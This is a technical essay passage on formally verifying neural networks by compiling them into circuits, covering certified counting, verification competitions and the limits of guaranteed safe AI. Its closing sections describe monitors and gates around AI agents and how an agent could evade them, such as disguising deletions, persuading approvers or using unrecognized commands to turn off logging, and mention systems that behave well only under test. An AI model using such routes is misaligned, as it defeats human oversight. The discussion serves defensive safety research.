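| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

A transformer that has learned a general rule seems much more likely to have a short program than one that has learned a patchwork of special cases. The five failures among formal languages show that learning a general rule isn't always enough for the translation to work. For example, the translation failed for brackets nested up to three deep because a linear step couldn't replace the normalization, although the translation succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve.

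Once we have a program, we can try to prove things about it for strings of every length, which no circuit with a fixed number of inputs can cover. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, do this for C-RASP, a restricted version of RASP that counts how often a condition has held so far. To recognize balanced brackets, a C-RASP program needs only a few rules:

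- Count the opening brackets and the closing brackets read so far.
- Record a violation wherever there are more closing than opening brackets.
- Accept the string if there has never been a violation and the two counts are equal at the end.

Jiang and colleagues convert each count in a C-RASP program into a running total that depends on the previous total and the current symbol. An existing model checker, Kind2, can then search for a string on which two programs give different outputs, or prove that there is none. No algorithm can answer this question for every pair of C-RASP programs, so the checker sometimes runs without reaching an answer.

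They used it to find shorter versions of programs already known to be correct. A search procedure proposes a shorter program that fits a set of examples, the checker compares it with the original, and any string on which they differ becomes a new example. This produced a provably equivalent program for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit. For balanced brackets, a program learned from 1,000 examples without the checker was right on 99.5% of test strings, while the loop with the checker found an exact one after 21 rounds.

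In a harder task, the procedure had to fit labeled examples without accepting any string that a given specification rejects. It succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

C-RASP has no program for parity, even though parity's OBDD is tiny. Jiang and colleagues report that transformers can't be trained to compute parity on strings of every length either, which is one reason to think that C-RASP describes what transformers learn.

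But their programs come from examples, not from trained transformers. Huang and colleagues prove that part of their own language is equivalent to C-RASP if the program rounds its intermediate results, so it might be possible to extract a program from a transformer and pass it to the checker. Neither group has done this. Any proof from the checker would apply to the extracted program, which at the 90% threshold could still disagree with the transformer on one in ten sampled inputs.

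## Checking the result, and when a solver does better without compiling

An answer read off a compiled circuit is only as reliable as the steps that produced it. Errors can enter at four points:

| Step | Example of an error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting the network to an exact model | a threshold becomes 13 instead of 12 | run both versions on every input of each neuron |
| Encoding the property | "fewer than four flips" replaces "up to four flips" | write the property twice, independently, and compare |
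| Compiling | the compiler loses a branch | ask a solver for an input on which circuit and network differ, or check a certificate |
| Answering the query | the code ignores variables that a path skips | enumerate small cases, and run a second counter |

If an error produces a false violation, we can discover it by running the network on the supposed counterexample. Errors that hide violations are more dangerous because they give us no counterexample to check.

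### Errors before compilation

Many binarized networks keep some real numbers from batch normalization. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-sign network in which 2,368 of 1.78 million parameters are real-valued. These numbers determine each neuron's threshold k, which the export rounds up to a whole number. If the exact value is 12 but floating-point code computes 12.0000001, k becomes 13. A neuron with 25 inputs then gives the wrong output whenever exactly 12 of its statements are true, which happens on about 15% of all possible inputs.

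This error is easy to find. A neuron with nine inputs has only 512 possible inputs, so we can try them all. Since a binarized neuron only counts, even one with 784 inputs needs just 785 tests, one per count. (This assumes that the code adds up the +1s and −1s before it adds any real number, since it can compute that sum exactly.)

For networks that remain real-valued, the order in which a program adds numbers can change a close decision. Earlier verification competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property that another refuted, and both results could be correct under the rules. In 2026, the organizers required every counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly and ran the networks in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical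 details.

The property can also be wrong. The competition's older file format had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the parsers differed in subtle ways. The format also describes a counterexample to the property, so "unsatisfiable" means the property holds, which is easy to reverse by mistake.

Counting can catch some of these mistakes. With 100 pixels, the region "up to four flips" contains 4,087,976 images. If we compile the region alone and count 166,751, we have encoded "fewer than four flips" by mistake. A count of 0 means that the region is empty, so every property holds trivially.

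Another way to test the whole system is to run it on problems with known answers. One competition benchmark converts 100 random clause lists, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks. Another contains problems with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, so a tool that reports a proof for one of these problems has a bug.

### Errors in the compiler and the query code

We can check a compiler with the equivalence query from the learning method of Shih, Darwiche and Choi, in which a SAT solver searches the region for an input on which the circuit and the network differ. The network's formula should come from a separately written encoding, because otherwise the circuit and the formula could contain the same mistake.

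BNNQuanalyst's diagrams divide the inputs in a region among the classes, so a test that needs much less computation is to check that the class counts add up to the size of the region. This test misses errors that move an input from one class to another.

Query code is short but can still be wrong. For example, a variable that appears in no clause doubles the number of solutions, so a program that ignores it reports half the correct count. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) tested their checker against full enumeration on more than 12 million small certificates, many of them deliberately damaged. The checker accepted only certificates with a correct count. They also ran two other counters on four large counts and got the same numbers.

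### Certified compilation

Testing can't rule out every compiler bug. Certified compilation removes the need to trust the compiler. A program supplied with the compiler writes a proof for each circuit, and a separate, simpler program checks the proof. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues developed such a system for compilers that turn clauses into d-DNNFs. They first published it in 2023 and describe it in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025). The certificate contains the circuit and a proof that it is equivalent to the clauses.

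We can illustrate the checks with the tiny network from the section on whole networks. It outputs class 1 when the clauses "x₂" and "x₁ or not-x₃" both hold. Its compiled circuit is "x₂ and (x₁ or (not-x₁ and not-x₃))".

1. **The circuit has the right structure.** The branches of each and-gate share no variables. The branches of the or-gate can't both be true, because they disagree about x₁. The one-pass count therefore works, and it gives 3.
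2. **The circuit implies the clauses.** The checker takes each clause and works upwards. A leaf implies the clause if it appears in it. An and-gate implies the clause if at least one branch does, and an or-gate if all its branches do. For "x₁ or not-x₃", both branches of the or-gate pass, so the whole circuit does.
3. **The clauses imply the circuit.** The certificate contains a refutation of the opposite. Suppose that both clauses hold but the circuit outputs 0. Then x₂ is on, so the or-gate must output 0. This means that x₁ is off and x₃ is on, which violates "x₁ or not-x₃".

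In step 3, each line of the proof lists the earlier lines it relies on, so the checker doesn't need to search. If the compiler had lost the branch "not-x₁ and not-x₃", the circuit would pass step 2 but no valid refutation would exist for step 3.

Step 3 is the step that matters for proving that violations are absent, because a circuit that passes it outputs 1 wherever the clauses hold and is therefore at least an upper circuit. It is also harder than step 2. Step 2 takes one pass per clause, and Fichte and Szeider reduce this to one pass per 63 clauses, while step 3 needs a refutation, which can be very large. To count the Latin squares of order 8, they needed 737 certificates totaling 7.9 terabytes, and checking took 90 hours.

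The checkers can have bugs too. Bryant and colleagues supply a fast checker written in C and a slower one proved correct in Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics. Fichte and Szeider found that the fast checker gave a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates, and they fixed it by changing one line. The Lean checker's proof depended on two unproved lemmas from a library, and Fichte and Szeider proved what was missing without having to change the program. Using this checker still requires trusting Lean's core, compiler and runtime.

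Their own tool produced theorems for 96 of 180 formulas from the 2022 Model Counting Competition, or 104 with more time to generate certificates. In the main run, all but one of the failures happened before checking, during compilation or certificate generation. For successful runs, the median times were 3.5 seconds to compile the formula, 30.3 seconds to generate the certificate and 15.7 seconds to check it.

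These certificates start from a list of clauses. For a neural network, someone must still prove that the clauses describe the network and the property correctly. Fichte and Szeider call such a proof an encoding lemma, and theirs for Latin squares takes 983 lines, including the argument for splitting the count into parts. BNNQuanalyst compiles layers directly, not from clauses, so its diagrams would need a different kind of certificate or a separate comparison with a clause encoding.

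### Solvers that treat a neuron as a count

A SAT solver can avoid compilation, but turning neurons into clauses creates huge formulas. In 2020, Jia and Rinard built a solver, MiniSatCS, that keeps each binarized neuron as a single constraint: the output y is 1 exactly when at least k of n statements are true. During the search, the solver applies four rules:

- If k statements are true, y must be 1.
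- If n − k + 1 statements are false, y must be 0.
- If y is 1 and n − k statements are false, the rest must be true.
- If y is 0 and k − 1 statements are true, the rest must be false.

The example neuron needs at least two of A, B and not-C to be true to output 1. If its output must be 1 and A is off, the third rule immediately forces B on and C off. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach scales to networks with thousands of neurons. However, standard proof formats for SAT solvers have no such rules, so nobody could check MiniSatCS's proofs independently.

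### Estimating a count

Counting doesn't require compilation if an estimate is good enough. In 2019, Baluta and colleagues introduced NPAQ, which writes a binarized network as clauses and passes them to an approximate counter. The counter adds parity constraints, each requiring an odd or even number of randomly chosen variables to be on. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain, the counter lists them and doubles their number once for each constraint added. For example, if a million inputs violate a property, about 61 should remain after 14 constraints, which gives an estimate of 61 × 2^14, or 999,424.

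The result comes with a stated error ε and a chance of failure δ:

Pr[true count/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count] ≥ 1 − δ

With the usual settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being between 56% and 180% of the true count. Zhang and colleagues compared 294 of NPAQ's estimates with exact counts and found all of them within 20%, much closer than the guarantee requires. Tightening the guarantee usually takes too long to be practical.

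An estimate of 0 proves that there are no violations only if the solver found no solutions before adding any random constraints. Otherwise, the constraints could have removed all the violations.

### Certified answers for binarized networks

Yang and colleagues combined these ideas in a solver that handles neurons and parity constraints directly and records its reasoning in an extended proof format. A checker, proved correct down to its machine code, then verifies the proof. They also built an approximate counter on the same solver, using a certificate design from *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024).

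They tested both on 960 robustness problems from Baluta and colleagues. In 835 of these, a counterexample exists and is easy to check by running the network. The other 125 need a proof that no counterexample exists. Each program had a limit of 500 seconds on yes-or-no questions and 5,000 seconds on counts.

| Task | Method | Answered | Answered and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving there is no counterexample (125) | clauses | 77 | 77 (62%) |
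| | weighted inequalities | 123 | 67 (54%) |
| | neurons handled directly | 125 | 124 (99%) |
| Estimating the count (960) | clauses | 663 | 41 (4%) |
| | neurons handled directly | 832 | 827 (86%) |

The older counter answered most of the problems, but its certificates were too large to check in time because they had to record a value for every extra variable in the clauses, and each network needs a very large number of these variables. Much of the improvement from 4% to 86% therefore comes from smaller certificates.

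The certificate for an estimated count lists the solutions that the counter found after adding its random constraints, with proofs that there were no others. It confirms that the program carried out the method correctly, but there is still a 20% chance that an unlucky choice of constraints gives a bad estimate.

The certificates also exposed a bug in the solver. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver rewrites the constraint by reversing all its statements, so that "fewer than k are true" becomes "at least n − k + 1 are false". The code that tracked newly assigned values didn't account for the reversal, so the solver drew wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues note that the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

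### Exact diagrams against approximate counters

BNNQuanalyst was usually much faster than NPAQ, even though its counts are exact. Zhang and colleagues ran both tools on 360 robustness problems. BNNQuanalyst solved all of them, while NPAQ ran out of time on 66 after eight hours. On the rest, BNNQuanalyst was 3 to 2,389 times faster, depending on the network, the distance and the version of the tool.

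The advantage shrinks as the region grows. These are average times for the network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons:

| Distance | NPAQ | BNNQuanalyst, one core | BNNQuanalyst, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two flips | 317 seconds | 0.76 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Up to three flips | 1,143 seconds | 34 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Up to four flips | 4,090 seconds | 576 seconds | 38 seconds |

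Each extra flip made NPAQ about 3.6 times slower, so at that rate it would take roughly 14,600 seconds for five flips. BNNQuanalyst took about 14,000 seconds for five flips on one core, averaged over a smaller set of images. For larger regions, computing an estimate may therefore be faster than building an exact diagram unless many processors are available.

Yang and colleagues didn't compare their 2025 counter with BNNQuanalyst, so it isn't clear which is faster, and the answer probably depends on the size of the region. They report that their counter was 218 times faster than the clause-based method, but that includes certification and covers only the 41 problems that both methods certified. Without certificates, the difference was much smaller, with their counter finishing 868 of the 960 problems and the clause-based counter 770. An exact counter that works on clauses finished 424.

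### Verifiers for large real-valued networks

The most widely used verifiers rely on bound propagation with branch-and-bound, which requires neither compiling the network nor making it discrete. Given a region of inputs, they compute lower and upper bounds for the neurons in each layer and then for the output. If these bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the region, or splits the problem into cases where a particular neuron is on or off, and recomputes the bounds for each part.

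In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are its results on three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small images, 10 classes | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
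| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The largest network that Zhang and colleagues compiled has about 47,000 weights, each +1 or −1. The networks in the last row have 50 to 80 times as many parameters, all real-valued. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark in that row and left out the images that a basic version of its method could verify, so the problems are harder than average. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems on a particularly difficult benchmark.

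These tools are less trustworthy than certified solvers. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave 1 such answer, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Agate is an early prototype with a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The published totals don't show how many of these answers were false proofs. Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding agent over two months, came second and had no incorrect answers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal.

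### Choosing a method

A solver is a better choice than compiling for a single yes-or-no question. For a binarized network, the solver can handle neurons directly and produce a certificate. For a large real-valued network, bound propagation is the practical option. If the region is too large to compile and a rough count is enough, an approximate counter can provide one.

Compiling makes sense for exact counts, explanations, or many questions about the same region. For the 100-input network and four flips, BNNQuanalyst took 576 seconds on one core. Nearly all of that time went into building the diagrams, and the count took about 0.2 seconds. The solver from Yang and colleagues needed about one second per yes-or-no problem, on different networks. At those speeds, compiling would save time only after several hundred yes-or-no questions about one region.

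## What compiled circuits can and cannot show about safety

We can check a safety property on a compiled circuit only if we can write it as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. Some properties fit easily. Suppose a network steers an aircraft. Its inputs encode the distance and direction of the nearest other aircraft, and it chooses between "left", "right" and "straight on". Half of the rule "never turn toward a nearby intruder" is then

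for every input x, if near(x) and on-the-left(x), then f(x) ≠ "left"

where "near" and "on-the-left" are tests on the inputs. We compile the decision "left", add the two conditions and check that no input satisfies all of them. The rule that a credit decision must ignore a protected attribute compares two inputs instead:

for all x and x′ that differ only in the attribute, f(x) = f(x′)

On an SDD or OBDD, the test for irrelevant inputs settles this.

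A network can satisfy either formula and still cause harm. Flying straight on may still lead to a collision, depending on how both aircraft move. A bank can satisfy the credit formula without any proof by deleting the attribute from the inputs, but the network may still refuse most applicants from one group because of their postcodes. To rule out these failures, we need facts about the world outside the network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call a mathematical description of such facts a world model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They point out that without a world model we can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, although we often care about how outcomes relate to inputs.

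| Property | What we need besides the network | Is there a usable formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Never turns toward a nearby intruder | nothing | yes |
| Credit decision ignores a protected attribute | nothing | yes |
| Two aircraft never come within 500 meters of each other | a model of how both aircraft fly | yes, relative to the model |
| Chatbot never gives harmful advice | a model of what people do with advice | no |
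| Chatbot never deceives | a way to read what it believes | no |

### Trying to formalize "never gives harmful advice"

Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice as an example of a property that is hard to formalize. We can see why by trying.

The simplest attempt to define a harmful reply uses a list of forbidden instructions, such as the recipe for a known nerve agent. Let Bad(y) be true if the reply y contains an item from the list, and require that Bad(f(x)) is false for every prompt x. This is a proper formula, and we could check it on a small enough model. But the list doesn't cover the same recipe in different words, in another language or spread over five replies.

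A trained classifier is more flexible. We can let c(x, y) be its estimate of the probability that reply y to prompt x is harmful, and require c(x, f(x)) < 0.01 for every x. This is still a formula, because the classifier is also a network. A proof would show only that the classifier scores every reply the model gives below 0.01. If the classifier misses one harmful reply in a thousand, a model that gives only those missed replies still satisfies the formula. Training a model to satisfy the formula could push it toward those replies. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it.

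A better classifier can't fully close the gap. Suppose a parent sorting out a medicine cabinet and someone planning a poisoning ask, in the same words, how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and both get the same correct answer. Because the inputs and outputs are identical, any formula over them must treat the two cases alike, either forbidding the helpful answer or allowing the harmful one.

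We could define harm by its consequences instead, and require for every prompt that

Pr[injury | reply] ≤ Pr[injury | no reply] + δ

This is much closer to what we mean, but it depends on the probability that a stranger who reads the reply will hurt someone, and nobody has a model that can estimate it. To be safe, we could forbid every reply that might raise that probability, but then the chatbot could say almost nothing.

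Ruling out deception poses a similar problem. To verify that a model "never asserts what it believes to be false", researchers need a function that reads beliefs from its internal state. They could train a small network to do this and even compile it, but a proof would then cover only that network's readings and would miss any belief it failed to detect. The formula would also allow statements that are true but misleading. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of a genuine photograph presented out of context.

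### The case for provable safety

Testing can miss unsafe behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A system that can tell when it is being tested could also behave well only during tests. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

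Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. A compiled circuit could serve as the verifier if both the network and the world model can be encoded in Boolean variables. With probabilities at the leaves, one pass over a d-DNNF gives the exact probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with a 9 for a reliable limit on the probability of failure. A 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read, and a circuit with millions of nodes is too large for that.

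The result can be no more reliable than the world model, and small errors add up. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, or 17 minutes at one decision per second. Keeping it at 99% over the same number of steps would require an ε of about 0.001%.

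In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose mostly avoiding the deployment of neural networks. They argue that networks are good at learning because gradient descent can adjust them smoothly, but that ordinary code can run the finished algorithm just as fast. They would therefore let a network learn a task, extract its algorithm as code, and prove that the code meets a specification. Secure hardware would run powerful software only if it came with such a proof. Proofs are easy to check, and one existing checker is only 300 lines of Python.

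This plan avoids the transfer problem that affects distilled decision trees, because we run the same code we verify. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede one of the main objections to verifying large networks, describing the insides of language models as "far too messy" for easy formal verification. The plan therefore depends entirely on extracting the code from the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a toy example, the binary addition program that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a recurrent network. Their method worked on about half of its small tasks, and the closest result for a GPT-2-scale model is Somani's rebuilt circuit for closing quotation marks.

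Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is correct, but the proof may amount to a list of every possible input. If every true statement of the form "no input violates this" had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. A network can therefore be safe in some respect even though the proof is too long for anyone to write down.

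### Physical effects and incomplete models

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

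Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We also couldn't measure a body precisely enough to start the simulation.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the programme, argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, we could compare each of a virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect people. This test works like an upper circuit because it would reject some useful gene therapies but should miss no virus that can enter a cell.

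That improves on simulating a whole body, but it requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers this kind of modeling far beyond current science. The specification is also narrower because it covers only infection by a virus. Dickson notes that someone could also cause harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving something more modest, that a synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. We could state this as a formula over the requested sequence, but like the list of forbidden recipes, it wouldn't cover unlisted pathogens.

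Software raises the same difficulty as biology. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader considers a program that talks to other computers. We can prove that the program has no memory errors. But to prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, we would need to know about every system it might contact. In the same comments, Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, and that the aim is to protect infrastructure from attack. If we control the database, we can replace it with one that has no such bug. This seems a good answer for power stations and data centers, but it doesn't cover systems that nobody has rebuilt.

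Some researchers hope agents can learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction of it together, correcting both as they go. It cites work in which researchers measured the error of such abstractions. These measurements are useful in the calculation above, but they only cover situations the agent has already encountered.

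### How the proposals have narrowed

The reply to critics abandons the approach for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

One proposal for an AI capable of manipulating people is to contain it. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, so it could convey at most one bit of its own choosing. This would work for the prime factors of a number, but not for a business plan or an essay, which have no unique correct version. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, and how anyone could specify that an AI doesn't exploit human psychology. These seem to be the right questions,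 and nobody has a good answer to the second.

The main public funder of this research, the British research agency ARIA, has also changed its plans. It started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialized AI to general tools for modeling and proof, and it now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. A firewall is a sensible first target because a simple one uses the bits in each packet's header to decide whether to pass or drop it, so its rules are already a Boolean function.

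### What AI-written proofs change

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought that major help against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. AI has already made large-scale verification of software practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, from the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and rule out memory errors for every input of up to 64 megabytes. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

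The specifications came largely from existing tests. "No input causes a memory error" means the same thing for every program, so nobody had to explain what each library was for. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows its published standard, but no such standard exists for harmless advice. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs now take little effort, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Wayne (2026) warns enthusiasts in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that some properties can't be expressed in TLA+, a popular language for specifying software. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems still have bugs.

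AI might remove some obstacles to compilation, but it can't remove the unconditional lower bounds on circuit size. If a network has no small DNNF, no compiler can produce one.

We can prove a property of a network without compiling the network into a DNNF. Suppose a network computes "A and g", where g is a function of the other inputs that has no small DNNF. The network has no small DNNF either, because setting A to 1 in such a DNNF would give a small DNNF for g. Yet we can prove in one line that the network outputs 0 whenever A is 0. An AI that is good at finding such proofs could verify individual properties of networks that we will never be able to compile. Better proof search therefore makes compilation less attractive for yes-or-no questions, but compilation keeps its advantage in exact counting. Better proof search should also help with certification, which requires a proof that a list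 of clauses describes the network correctly.

It is unclear how often large networks have short proofs. The shortest proofs Gross and colleagues found gave weak guarantees, even for tiny models they understood well.

### A small circuit around a large model

Since a large model is too big to compile, we could verify something small that stands between it and the world. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files, and a gate receives three facts about each action that the agent proposes:

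- D: the action deletes a file.
- B: a backup of the file exists.
- H: a person has approved the action.

The gate allows the action if "not-D or (B and H)" is true. Checking all eight combinations confirms that no deletion passes without a backup and an approval. This holds however capable the agent is and whatever it is trying to do.

The agent could still overwrite a file with blanks, which the program that computes D might record as an edit. It could also persuade someone to approve a deletion, or find a way to act without passing through the gate. None of these failures would contradict the proof, because the formula contains only D, B and H.

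Engineers can write such a gate by hand, so compilation is more useful if the gate is itself a trained network. Imagine a monitor that reads 60 yes-or-no warning signs from an agent's session, such as "turns off logging" and "sends data outside the company", and decides whether to raise an alarm. Trying all 2^60 combinations is impractical. If the network is sparse, compiling it is probably feasible, judging by Shi and colleagues' classifiers with 256 inputs. With an OBDD of the monitor, we could then establish that:

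- the alarm sounds whenever those two signs are present, whatever the other 58 are
- an additional warning sign never silences the alarm
- a known number of combinations with at least five signs raise no alarm.

These guarantees would be valuable for a component that an agent might try to fool. They cover how the monitor responds to the signs it receives, but not whether those signs are extracted correctly. If the extraction program doesn't recognize an unusual command that turns off logging, the monitor never receives the sign. An agent trying to avoid the alarm would do best to look for such commands, and the proof wouldn't make them harder to find.

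For physical systems, a backup controller allows a stronger guarantee. The reply to critics describes a design called black-box simplex, in which a powerful controller works alongside a simple, more cautious one. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can bring the system back to safety from it. The design works as follows:

1. Start in a recoverable state.
2. Before each action by the powerful controller, check that every state it could lead to is also recoverable.
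3. If so, allow the action. If not, hand over to the simple controller.

The system never leaves the recoverable states while the powerful controller is in charge, so the simple controller can always take over in time. We don't need to know anything about how the powerful controller works. Ammann includes systems like this, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, among the programme's intended applications.

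The remaining parts to verify are the backup, the check in step 2 and the model of the physics. Compiled networks and decision trees could serve as the backup, but even small ones can be hard to verify, as König and colleagues found with their CartPole trees.

A guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, so monitoring a system while it runs can still be useful, although another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. A second monitor can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to the backup when they disagree. This helps only if the disagreement appears while the backup can still handle the situation.

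The design also needs a safe state to return to. For example, a cart can slow down, and a power grid can disconnect a faulty line. A language model's backup might be to refuse the next request, but that doesn't undo a dangerous answer someone has already read.
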